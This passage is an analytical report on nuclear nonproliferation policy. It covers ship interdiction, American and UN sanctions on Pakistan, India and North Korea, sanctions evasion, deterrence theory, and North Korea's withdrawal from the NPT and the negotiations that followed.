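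Participants act under the laws they already have. A government can search a ship in its own port and, to some extent, in its own waters. On the high seas, only the country whose flag a ship flies can authorise a boarding, except in cases of piracy, stateless ships and a few others. The United States has tried to make authorisation easier to get through agreements with countries that register large merchant fleets, such as Liberia and Panama. Under the Liberian agreement, American officers may board if Liberia does not answer their request within two hours.

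A flag state's consent does not always lead to an inspection. In 2011 the US Navy followed the Light, a ship registered in Belize and suspected of carrying North Korean missile parts to Myanmar. Belize agreed to an inspection, but the North Korean captain refused, and the Americans did not board by force. The pressure made the ship turn back without delivering its cargo, but nobody confirmed what was in the hold.

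Interception works best against a buyer who needs many deliveries. If a project needs k shipments, and the authorities independently stop each with probability q, the chance that they catch at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Suppose, for illustration, that each shipment has a 5 per cent chance of being seized. A project that needs 30 shipments then has a 79 per cent chance of losing at least one. One seizure can expose the rest of the operation, as when cargo from the ship BBC China led investigators to a workshop in South Africa. A warhead design, however, needs only one delivery and can be sent as a computer file, which a navy cannot intercept.

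Official claims of the initiative's success warrant some caution. RUSI's *The nuclear black market* calls the interception of the BBC China the initiative's first major success and counts 11 interceptions by mid-2005, but some officials later said the operation against the ship was separate from the initiative. Governments publish few details of the other interceptions.

### Russia and North Korea trade weapons technology

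Since 2022 the most important arms trade involving an outsider has been between North Korea and Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, South Korea and Japan, then set up their own monitoring team. In May 2025 this team reported that North Korea had sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles during 2024 for use against Ukraine. It also said that Russia had supplied air-defence equipment in return, and that data from the missiles' use in combat had helped North Korea improve their guidance.

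The evidence of nuclear help is much weaker. South Korean newspapers reported in September 2025 that Russia had given North Korea reactor modules for a nuclear-powered submarine, but they cited unnamed officials and offered no public proof.

Article I of the NPT forbids Russia from helping North Korea make nuclear weapons, but the treaty has no rule about missile guidance. The first two duties in Resolution 1540 do not cover trade between governments. Security Council sanctions do forbid Russia from helping North Korea with missile guidance, but Russia can veto any attempt by the Council to enforce them. Intercepting ships would do little, because the two countries share a land border and a railway.

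### How far duties about transfers can replace membership

A holdout can keep its own bomb and still promise not to arm others, so this promise is much easier to obtain than treaty membership. It also usually serves the holdout's interests, since a government with nuclear weapons gains little when a rival's allies get them too. India and Pakistan refuse to discuss joining the treaty, but both have written export controls into law and sent reports to the 1540 Committee.

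Such duties help most when a government wants to stop leaks from its own laboratories and companies, and have far less effect on one that intends to sell. The North Korean cargo that probably went to Syria's reactor arrived in 2006, two years after Resolution 1540 became binding on both countries.

These measures also provide no equivalent of the treaty's inspections. IAEA inspectors can count an ordinary member state's nuclear material and notice if some is missing, whereas the 1540 Committee reads what governments choose to send. No supply network on the scale of Khan's has come to light in Pakistan since 2004. Better controls may well be the reason, but another network could also have gone undetected, since Khan's had been selling for about 16 years before the seizure of the BBC China exposed it.

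## Imposing costs: sanctions on Pakistan, India and North Korea

While export controls withhold the goods a weapons programme needs, sanctions put pressure on the whole state by cutting off its aid, loans, arms purchases or ordinary trade. Of the four holdout states, Pakistan, India and North Korea have faced sanctions over their nuclear programmes. Israel, whose undeclared arsenal Washington decided to tolerate, has not.

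Governments impose nuclear sanctions to deter other states from starting a weapons programme, to stop one already under way, or to slow it down by making it more expensive. Sanctions did not stop Pakistan, India or North Korea from building nuclear weapons. It is harder to tell whether those sanctions deterred other states, because a programme that never began leaves little evidence.

### American sanctions laws, 1976 to 1985

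The United States can punish a holdout state without that state's consent, because Congress decides which countries receive American aid and exports. Between 1976 and 1985, Congress passed three laws, each named after a senator, that shaped American policy towards Pakistan and India until 2001.

The Symington Amendment of 1976 ended economic and military aid to any country that supplied or received enrichment or reprocessing technology without comprehensive safeguards. The Glenn Amendment of 1977 set separate rules for reprocessing and added a penalty for testing a nuclear device, and Congress made that penalty much harsher in 1994. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 applied only to Pakistan.

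| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Who could waive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington, 1976 | Supplying or receiving enrichment technology without comprehensive safeguards | Loss of economic and military aid | The president, if vital American interests were at stake and the country gave assurances that it would not build a bomb |
| Glenn, 1977 (reprocessing) | Supplying or receiving reprocessing technology | Loss of economic and military aid | The president, on security or nonproliferation grounds |
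| Glenn, 1977 (testing, as expanded in 1994) | Testing a nuclear device or receiving one | Loss of most aid, arms, credit and bank loans, and of many high-technology exports | Only Congress, by passing a new law |
| Pressler, 1985 | No yearly presidential certificate that Pakistan had no nuclear device | Loss of aid and arms sales | Only Congress, by passing a new law |

The testing penalty also requires the American government to oppose loans from international lenders such as the World Bank. *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (Highsmith, 2023) notes that American opposition has effectively blocked such loans in the past. Highsmith, a former State Department lawyer who worked on the 1998 cases, recalls that people thought of the penalty as a "death sentence" because it was so broad and the president could not waive it. The penalty exempts only food and humanitarian and medical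 aid.

Denying the president a waiver makes the threat of sanctions more believable, because a foreign government cannot hope to talk the president out of imposing them. But once a country has tested a nuclear device, the president also cannot offer to lift the sanctions in exchange for restraint.

### Pakistan loses its aid twice

Pakistan first lost American aid in 1977, over its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and got it back after France withdrew from the sale. In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off aid again, this time under the Symington amendment, because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant at Kahuta.

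In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for supporting the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". The Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16 fighters. The administration could not use the Symington waiver without reliable assurances that Pakistan would not build a bomb, so in 1981 Congress passed a six-year exemption for Pakistan.

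Senators Glenn and Alan Cranston proposed in 1984 that aid continue only if the president certified that Pakistan neither had a nuclear device nor was developing one. The administration could not honestly have certified this, and it preferred Pressler's version, which required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a device and that American aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Pakistan could therefore enrich uranium and make bomb components without losing its aid, provided it did not have a complete device. Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the certificate every year through 1989.

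In October 1990 Bush declined to sign the certification. Pakistan had become less useful to Washington after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan 20 months earlier, and American intelligence had concluded that Pakistan had advanced its weapons program that year. Both changes probably contributed to his decision. Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in aid. It had also paid about $658 million for 28 more F-16s, which the United States stored in Arizona instead of delivering. In 1995 Congress eased the restrictions on economic aid and released some military equipment, but not the aircraft.

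The cut-off may have slowed the programme a little. In 1992 Pakistan's foreign secretary said that the country had the components for a bomb but had frozen its production of weapons-grade uranium. However, Pakistan kept what it had already made, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The penalty came too late to stop Pakistan from acquiring the means to build a bomb. It may also have been counterproductive, since a country with fewer modern aircraft has more reason to rely on nuclear weapons, and during the 1990s Pakistan turned to North Korea for missiles.

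American aid did not work as a reward either. In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a debate about political scientist Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*, Andrew Coe argues that American inducements failed because Pakistan expected to receive them whether or not it gave up the bomb. The aid continued in the 1980s while the enrichment plant was running, which supports his argument. Miller thinks a more valuable offer, such as a stronger formal alliance, might have worked.

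### The tests of May 1998

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998, and President Bill Clinton imposed the Glenn sanctions at once. He then tried to dissuade Pakistan from testing by offering to seek repeal of the Pressler amendment and deliver the F-16s Pakistan had paid for. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May. Its government faced intense pressure at home to match India, and it had some reason to doubt an American promise because it had already waited eight years for the aircraft.

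On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which condemned the tests and demanded that both countries conduct no more. It called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles and producing weapons material, and urged them to join the NPT without conditions. The resolution imposed no penalties. Neither country gave up its programme or joined the treaty, but neither has tested since. India had announced a moratorium before the resolution passed, so the council can take only limited credit for the halt in testing. Fear of fresh sanctions is one plausible reason the moratorium has lasted.

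The sanctions cost India little in the short term. The World Bank postponed $865 million in loans, about 0.2 per cent of India's annual output, and much of this lending was delayed rather than lost. In August 1998 India raised $4.2 billion by selling bonds to Indians living abroad, and its economy grew by about 6 per cent that year.

Pakistan was much more vulnerable because it depended on the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other lenders to service its foreign debt. On the day of its first test, the government froze foreign-currency bank accounts to prevent a run on them. Pakistan's reserves then fell below $1 billion, and the country came close to default.

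The US International Trade Commission concluded in 1999 that the sanctions had a small overall effect on India and a larger one on Pakistan. Highsmith thinks both economies suffered significantly, partly because they lost foreign investment well after the sanctions ended. Nobody has a firm total for the cost, and the sanctions' effect is hard to isolate. Investors were also leaving many Asian markets in 1998 because of the region's financial crisis, and some would have avoided two hostile neighbors with new nuclear weapons even without sanctions.

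Within weeks, Congress began to relax the sanctions it had required. In July 1998 it exempted credit for farm exports because American wheat growers were about to lose sales to Pakistan. In October it let the president waive most of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton soon used this power to ease restrictions on both India and Pakistan and to allow an IMF rescue of Pakistan. A 1999 law removed the time limit. George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when the United States again needed Pakistan's help for a war in Afghanistan.

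The full "death sentence" had therefore lasted about six months. A government considering a test could conclude that Washington would soon forgive it, especially if its country was strategically useful. But Highsmith warns that Congress might refuse to pass waivers for the next country, delay them, or leave some sanctions in place.

### UN sanctions on North Korea

The United States had little aid or trade to withdraw from North Korea, so pressure had to come from other countries, above all China, North Korea's main trading partner. The Security Council's sanctions, which bind every UN member, grew more severe between 2006 and 2017, as Ford recounts in the Fletcher Forum of World Affairs. China and Russia voted for all the resolutions below.

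| Resolution | Date | Preceding event | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1718 | October 2006 | First nuclear test | Bans on trade in heavy weapons and on sales of nuclear, missile and luxury goods to North Korea |
| 1874 | June 2009 | Second nuclear test | Ban on all North Korean arms exports, and a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
| 2094 | March 2013 | Third nuclear test | Limits on banking and on transfers of bulk cash |
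| 2270 | March 2016 | Fourth nuclear test and a satellite launch | Inspection of all cargo to and from North Korea, and partial bans on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 | November 2016 | Fifth nuclear test | Coal exports capped at about $401 million or 7.5 million tonnes a year, whichever was lower |
| 2371 | August 2017 | Two long-range missile tests | Full bans on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
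| 2375 | September 2017 | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports, and a cap on refined oil imports of 2 million barrels a year |
| 2397 | December 2017 | Another long-range missile test | Refined oil cap lowered to 500,000 barrels a year, crude oil capped at 4 million, and all overseas workers to go home within two years |

The early resolutions targeted the weapons programme and the ruling elite's luxuries. From 2016 the UN Security Council targeted North Korea's export income as a whole. Exports fell by more than 90 per cent, from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency. Total trade fell by more than half, from $6.5 billion to $2.8 billion. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5 per cent in 2017 and 4.1 per cent in 2018.

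The trade figures overstate the loss because they rely on reports from North Korea's trading partners and leave out smuggling. Trade fell below $1 billion in 2020, mainly because North Korea closed its borders during the pandemic. By 2023 it had returned to roughly its 2018 level.

A large loss of income does not necessarily slow a weapons programme. Suppose the programme takes a share s of the state's income and sanctions reduce that income by a fraction f. The government can keep spending on weapons constant by raising the share to

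s′ = s / (1 − f)

If, for illustration, the programme takes 5 per cent of the state's income and sanctions halve that income, the government can maintain its spending by raising the share to 10 per cent. A dictatorship can make the population bear the difference. North Korea has not conducted a nuclear test since September 2017, but it has continued to make weapons material, and SIPRI's estimate of its arsenal rose from between 10 and 20 warheads in early 2017 to about 60 in 2026. The programme might have grown faster without sanctions, but there is no good estimate of how much faster.

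### Evasion and the loss of the UN monitors

North Korea evades the sanctions in several ways. Tankers deliver oil above the cap by transferring it from ship to ship at sea, often with their tracking transponders off, and North Korea exports coal the same way. Its hackers also steal cryptocurrency. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, roughly six times the country's reported exports for all of 2018.

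For 15 years a panel of UN experts investigated such schemes and named the ships, companies and governments involved. Russia ended the panel's work by vetoing the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, although 13 of the council's 15 members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel had been investigating Russia's purchases of North Korean weapons, which the sanctions forbid. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they remain legally binding on Russia too.

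The panel closed at the end of April 2024. Its replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), has eleven members: Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea and the United States. Russia cannot veto its work. But the team has no UN mandate, its other members are all allies or close partners of the United States, and much of its information comes from members' own governments. Countries that dislike its findings can dismiss them more easily than those of a UN body.

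MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (16 September 2026), estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans are working in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for sending them home. In 2025 they earned their government between $450 million and $800 million. By comparison, North Korea exported about $2.8 billion of goods in 2016, before the toughest sanctions.

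China hosts the most North Korean workers, between 20,000 and 70,000. It sent 10,000 to 20,000 home between 2023 and 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived in the year to January 2026. Another 15,000 to 30,000 were in Russia at the end of 2025, some of them building military drones at Alabuga in Tatarstan. Russia gives many of its North Korean workers student visas to disguise what they are doing. The North Korean state takes 80 to 90 per cent of workers' wages, and some workers end up owing it money.

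These estimates are rough. If the low estimate for workers goes with the low estimate for income, and the high with the high, each worker brought in between about $7,900 and $12,600 in 2025. That is more than the $7,500 average wage the team gives for Russia, and it finds that wages in China are often lower. The most likely explanation is that a small number of information technology workers, who can earn up to $10,000 a month in remote jobs, raise the average. Even the lowest estimate means that a ban binding on every UN member has failed to end the trade.

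North Korea accused the team of fabricating the report and said that new sanctions would not block its development (Reuters, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026). In October the United States, Australia and the European Union announced further sanctions (Yonhap, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, 2026). The European measures were part of a package against 1,569 people and organisations, most of them in Russia's arms industry (Reddy, *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, 2026). Sanctions by individual governments can block payments and travel through their own territory, but not wages paid in roubles at a building site in Russia.

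### Programmes that never began

Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that cases like Pakistan, India and North Korea make sanctions look less effective than they are, because the states that end up under sanctions are mostly those that were least likely to change course in response.

The argument depends on what a government expects before it starts. Let B be the value it places on having a bomb, C the cost that sanctions would impose, and p the probability it assigns to facing them. It starts a programme if

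B > p × C

If the sanctions then arrive, their cost is certain, and the government continues as long as B is greater than C. Sanctions therefore stop a running programme only when

p × C < B < C

If the threat is completely believable, p equals 1 and no government can fall within this range, because any government the penalty would sway has already decided not to start.

The table applies this reasoning to ten imaginary countries. Each values the bomb at 5.5, and sanctions would cost the first country 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10.

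| Policy | Programmes started | Stopped by sanctions | Success rate once imposed | Programmes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat and no sanctions | 10 | None imposed | None imposed | 10 |
| Unexpected sanctions | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| Sanctions everyone expects | 5 | 0 | 0% | 5 |

Sanctions prevent five bombs in both the second and third rows, but anyone who counted only the cases where a government imposed sanctions would call the third policy a complete failure. Matthew Fuhrmann, another contributor to the roundtable, compares this to judging speed limits by the number of fines while ignoring the drivers who slow down.

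*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* tests the idea on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, using a new data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. Miller treats the threat of sanctions as credible from the late 1970s, once Congress had passed sanctions laws and Washington had begun to use them regularly. Countries that depend on the United States have the most to lose, and his later book measures this dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops.

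Consistent with this argument, sanctions since the late 1970s have generally failed to halt programmes under way, but states that depend heavily on the United States have been less likely to start one. Miller's book counts 22 cases in which the United States sanctioned a programme already under way, and only three successes, or 14 per cent. By contrast, nearly a dozen countries began weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile of his research. Neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral dissertation, Miller (2014) concludes that the threat of sanctions largely explains the decline in new programmes.

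The few successes against programmes already under way also fit this explanation, because the governments involved had misjudged the risk. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed and did not expect to face sanctions. Both relied on the United States for their defence and gave way under its pressure. Iraq, and for a time Iran, underestimated the cost because they faced broad international sanctions, not just American ones.

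Civil nuclear power can make a state more vulnerable to sanctions. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, partly for this reason.

The theory fits the four outsiders fairly well. Israel, India and Pakistan had all begun work before 1976, when they had little reason to expect punishment, and North Korea had almost nothing to lose from an American embargo.

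### How much credit sanctions deserve

Saunders and colleagues mostly accept that the threat of sanctions helped, but they question how much of the change it explains. One problem is timing, since the NPT took effect in 1970, the major nuclear exporters agreed on their first guidelines in 1975, and American sanctions laws followed almost immediately. Fuhrmann suspects that some of the effect statistically attributed to sanctions may be due to the treaty, and Julia Macdonald makes the same point about the exporters' guidelines.

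Miller replies that the treaty alone did not deter enough countries, since Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all began programmes between 1970 and 1976. His models still find that dependence on the United States had an effect after accounting for treaty ratification. He also asks why export controls would have restrained only America's friends, when the Soviet Union and the main European suppliers applied them too. His argument about export controls is good, but the one about the treaty is less conclusive, because the treaty had few years to take effect before the laws were passed. Miller admits that its separate influence is hard to determine.

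Macdonald also notes that the book infers what governments believed from what they did. Taiwan, for example, may have taken American threats seriously but carried on because it thought it could hide the work or feared that Washington would abandon it anyway. Miller concedes that these governments' internal records would have improved the book, and that few are available.

Jayita Sarkar doubts that the policy was as consistent as the theory requires. Washington overlooked Pakistan's programme during the Afghan war, and Carter allowed fuel shipments to India after the 1978 law on nuclear exports. She also argues that America's economic decline in the 1970s reduced its influence over its allies, and that the sanctions laws mainly pacified critics in Congress. Miller answers that the United States threatened and used sanctions far more often after 1964 than before, including against allies, and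 that it ended the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. The exceptions probably weakened the threat for countries that thought Washington needed them, but they do not seem to have persuaded many others to risk sanctions.

The countries with most to lose from American sanctions usually have American protection as well, so it is hard to tell which of the two restrains them. A government with American troops on its soil would lose a lot under sanctions, but it may also see little benefit in nuclear weapons because it already feels safe. Protection does not seem to have been enough by itself, since South Korea and Taiwan both started weapons programmes while they had it. However, both had begun to doubt it in the early 1970s, when the United States was withdrawing troops from Asia and improving relations with China. Sanctions and protection also overlap, because the most powerful sanction Washington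 could threaten was to end that protection.

The Soviet Union also deserves some of the credit, since American sanctions can explain little of its allies' restraint. Coe argues that the superpowers worked together to prevent proliferation because each expected that if it let its friends have the bomb, the other would do the same.

### Relief and exemptions

A threat of sanctions also has to include a believable promise not to punish a government that complies. If r is the chance that it will face the same costs even after giving up the bomb, the threat deters it only when

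B < (p − r) × C

If r is as high as p, the government gains nothing by holding back, however severe the sanctions are. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), a commentary for the Center for a New American Security, Miller argues that the United States has created this problem for itself. Iraq remained under sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons programmes in the 1990s. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 in exchange for relief, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow its government. Miller recommends faster and more substantial sanctions relief, and closer consultation with Congress so that the next president is less likely to reverse a deal.

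Five years later, in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, Miller (2024) was still worried about adversaries, because they were learning to protect their economies from sanctions and had less reason to trust American promises. He thought the United States could still restrain Japan and South Korea, because they depend on it for their security.

That judgement assumes that Washington wants to restrain them. Bell et al. (2023) attribute the past success of American nonproliferation policy to the country's power and to agreement between its political parties, which made its threats and promises credible over the long term. But Dalton (2026) reports that some officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw now see merit in "friendly" proliferation, in which American allies would get their own bombs.

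If South Korea tested a weapon today, the president could waive or ignore several penalties, but the ban on arms sales and the Glenn sanctions would apply until Congress changed the law. Highsmith thinks these could damage an ally's economy and military readiness. Miller's evidence suggests that this risk has deterred Washington's friends more than other countries, and a promise to exempt them would remove it.

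## Responding to a member that leaves: North Korea and Iran

South Korea could not lawfully build a bomb while it belonged to the nonproliferation treaty, but it could leave first. Article X lets any member withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give all other members and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing those events. Withdrawal does not depend on anyone accepting the reasons. The treaty gives the Security Council no power to refuse the notice, although the Council could act separately if it found a threat to international peace.

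The drafters took most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's withdrawal clause from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but added requirements that a departing state explain its decision and notify the UN Security Council. Governments that were giving up nuclear weapons wanted to be able to leave if a rival acquired them, so a treaty without a withdrawal clause would probably have attracted fewer members.

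The right to leave is more dangerous because of what a state can lawfully do before it leaves. Under Article IV, a member may enrich uranium, separate plutonium and train the necessary staff, as long as inspectors can check the material. Its comprehensive safeguards agreement ends when its membership does, so inspectors lose their rights but the state keeps the plants, skills and material. Under general treaty law, the state remains responsible for any breaches it committed as a member, but this doesn't apply if it followed the rules until it left.

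When a state gives notice that it is leaving, other governments have three months to react, plus however long the state still needs to make a bomb once the inspectors have gone. That remaining work could take several years for a state with one research reactor, but only a few weeks for a state with a stock of nearly weapons-grade uranium and a hidden enrichment plant. In the second case, the notice period would be most of the warning.

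### What inspectors found at Yongbyon

North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985 under Soviet pressure, in return for a promise of Soviet power reactors that never arrived. In 1986 it started up a small reactor of its own at Yongbyon. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force, but North Korea took more than six years.

In May 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors tested this by wiping surfaces in the laboratory and analysing the dust. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then starts to build up again from zero. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241, the time since separation is approximately

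t = 14.3 × ln(1 + R) / ln 2

A ratio of 10 per cent, for example, means that the plutonium was separated about two years earlier. The North Korean samples had several ages, which pointed to separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium also did not match the waste it had supposedly come from. North Korea had therefore separated more than it declared, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms. American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

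Two sites near the reactor seemed likely to hold waste that would settle the question. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused, saying they were military. On 12 March it gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty, citing American and South Korean military exercises and the agency's bias. It then opened talks with the United States, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced that it had suspended the withdrawal.

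### The Agreed Framework

The next crisis came in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading about 8,000 spent fuel rods from the reactor. It refused to let inspectors set aside the rods that could have shown how much plutonium it had made earlier. The Clinton administration prepared to seek UN sanctions and studied an attack on Yongbyon. In June former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and returned with a North Korean offer to freeze the program, and on 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva.

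| Commitment | What happened |
|---|---|
| North Korea freezes its reactor, two larger ones under construction and its reprocessing plant, with inspectors present | Kept from November 1994 to December 2002 |
| North Korea stores the 8,000 fuel rods safely until they can go abroad | Technicians sealed them in cans, but they never left |
| North Korea accounts for its past plutonium before key reactor parts arrive | Never done, and the parts never arrived |
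| North Korea carries out its 1992 pledge to South Korea not to enrich uranium | Broken by secret purchases of centrifuge technology |
| The United States arranges two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003 | Builders poured the first concrete in August 2002 and never finished |
| The United States supplies 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor runs | Mostly delivered, often late, until late 2002 |
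| Both sides move towards normal political and economic relations | Washington eased some sanctions, but neither side opened an embassy |

The promised reactors were light-water reactors, the most common type of power reactor. They can produce plutonium too, but they need enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. Operators also have to shut them down to remove the fuel, and a shutdown is hard to hide from inspectors. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to build them for about $4.6 billion, and South Korea agreed to pay 70 per cent.

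Both sides were slow to carry out the deal. Weeks after the signing, opponents of the deal won control of the US Congress, and in later years they funded the oil reluctantly. North Korea landed commandos in South Korea from a submarine in 1996 and fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, which made it harder for South Korea and Japan to justify paying for its reactors.

### Collapse and withdrawal

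By the late 1990s American intelligence had signs of North Korea's centrifuge deals with Pakistan. In October 2002 James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state under George W. Bush, confronted officials in Pyongyang with the evidence. The American delegation was convinced that the officials had admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea later denied this. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in November. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and ordered the inspectors out.

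On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day. It argued that it had served all but one day of its notice in 1993 and needed to serve only the last one.

Article X has no provision for suspending a notice. Many lawyers think North Korea revoked its notice in 1993 and had to start again with a full three months and a new statement of reasons. On that view, it was still a member until at least April 2003. This objection only delays the exit, unless the notice was so defective that it had no effect. Some governments also object that a state already in breach should not be able to escape by leaving. That argument is morally stronger, but Article X does not make withdrawal conditional on compliance.

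Treaty members avoided deciding whether North Korea was still a member. At their meeting in spring 2003, the chairman took charge of North Korea's nameplate and the delegates agreed not to debate its status. The Security Council later demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal. Leaving the question open meant members did not have to concede that a state could break the treaty and then leave it, but it placed no practical limit on North Korea's later actions.

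The IAEA's board reported the case to the Security Council in February 2003. China opposed any punishment, and the council imposed no broad sanctions until North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006. Another government could conclude that leaving the treaty was safe and that only a test would bring sanctions.

### How much plutonium the freeze prevented

A reactor of the Yongbyon type makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces in a day:

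plutonium in kilograms ≈ 0.0009 × heat output in megawatts × days at full power

The small reactor produces about 25 megawatts of heat. If it runs at full power for 270 days a year, it makes about 6 kilograms of plutonium annually, roughly enough for one bomb. The medium reactor, which North Korea was building on the same site, would have produced about 200 megawatts of heat. At 300 days a year, it would have made about 54 kilograms of plutonium annually.

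| What might have happened from 1995 to 2002 without the freeze | Plutonium made | Bombs' worth, at 6 kg each |
|---|---|---|
| The small reactor runs for all eight years | 48 kg | 8 |
| The medium reactor also runs for two of those years | 156 kg | 26 |
| The medium reactor also runs for four of those years | 264 kg | 44 |

Eight bombs' worth is the safest estimate, because the small reactor already worked. The larger figures depend on whether North Korea could have finished the medium reactor, and its engineers might well have run into trouble. The table leaves out a third, much larger reactor because its construction was less advanced. Both unfinished reactors decayed during the freeze and North Korea never completed either, so this part of the gain was permanent.

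The 8,000 stored rods contained another 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for four or five bombs. The freeze only delayed the separation of this plutonium, which North Korea said it had completed in 2003. The United States spent about $400 million on the arrangement, and South Korea and Japan paid most of the roughly $1.5 billion spent on the two power reactors.

Supporters of the deal say it worked until Washington abandoned it. Only the plutonium plants were close to supplying an arsenal, and they stood idle for eight years. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited Yongbyon several times, argues in *Hinge Points* (2023) that American leaders repeatedly failed to weigh the technical risks of walking away. In 2002 they gave up a freeze on plutonium production to punish an enrichment programme that had yet to produce anything significant. The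 CIA expected that programme to have a working plant by the middle of the decade. North Korea first showed one to outsiders in November 2010, when Hecker saw about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon.

Critics answer that the deal gave North Korea time to pursue a secret programme. North Korea was buying centrifuge technology while it accepted American oil, and by 2000 President Clinton could no longer certify to Congress that the country was not seeking to enrich uranium. The freeze also left North Korea's facilities in place, and its reactor was running again within about two months of the inspectors' expulsion. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, wrote in his memoirs that the intelligence on enrichment was "the hammer I had been looking for" to break the agreement.

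The critics have a strong case about North Korea's intentions, since the purchases began well before Bush took office. Some supporters describe the purchases as insurance against American delays, but the public evidence is not enough to establish whether that was the motive. Supporters have a much better case than the critics about the material itself. The freeze prevented the production of at least eight bombs' worth of plutonium, and nobody has shown that the secret programme produced even one bomb's worth of uranium in the same years.

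In 2002 Washington could also have repeated the approach it took four years earlier, when it suspected North Korea of hiding a reactor in a mountain at Kumchang-ri. It had kept the agreement going and negotiated a visit in return for food aid, and in 1999 American experts found empty tunnels. The same approach might have failed with enrichment, because centrifuges are far easier to hide than a reactor, but continued oil shipments would have given Washington something to withhold while it negotiated.

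### The six-party talks and the Trump–Kim summits

From August 2003 China hosted talks with North Korea, South Korea, Japan, Russia and the United States. In a joint statement in September 2005, North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and returning to the treaty "at an early date". Four days earlier the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money. Macau's authorities froze about $25 million, and North Korea boycotted the talks and tested its first bomb the following year.

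The talks then produced a second freeze. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It would receive aid worth another 950,000 tonnes if it disabled the plants and declared its nuclear programmes. Inspectors returned in July 2007. In June 2008 North Korea handed over a declaration and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

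This agreement also broke down over verification. The United States wanted a written right for inspectors to take samples, the technique that had exposed North Korea in 1992, and North Korea refused. The last round of talks broke up in December 2008. In April 2009 the Security Council criticised a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the talks. It tested a second bomb in May.

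Donald Trump tried negotiating with Kim Jong Un directly. When they met in Singapore in June 2018, Kim promised to "work toward" the complete denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula, without defining the phrase or setting a timetable. In Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the UN sanctions that had most harmed the civilian economy since 2016. Trump wanted North Korea to give up more, including enrichment plants it had not declared, and the meeting ended early.

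Kim was asking for most of the pressure to end in return for giving up part of the programme. But Yongbyon was his only source of plutonium and one of his main sources of enriched uranium. SIPRI put the North Korean arsenal at 20 to 30 warheads at the start of 2019, compared with about 60 today. An agreement on Yongbyon alone would probably have slowed that growth, although enrichment would have continued elsewhere.

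In September 2022 North Korea passed a law declaring itself a nuclear-armed state, and Kim said he would never bargain the weapons away.

### New construction at Yongbyon

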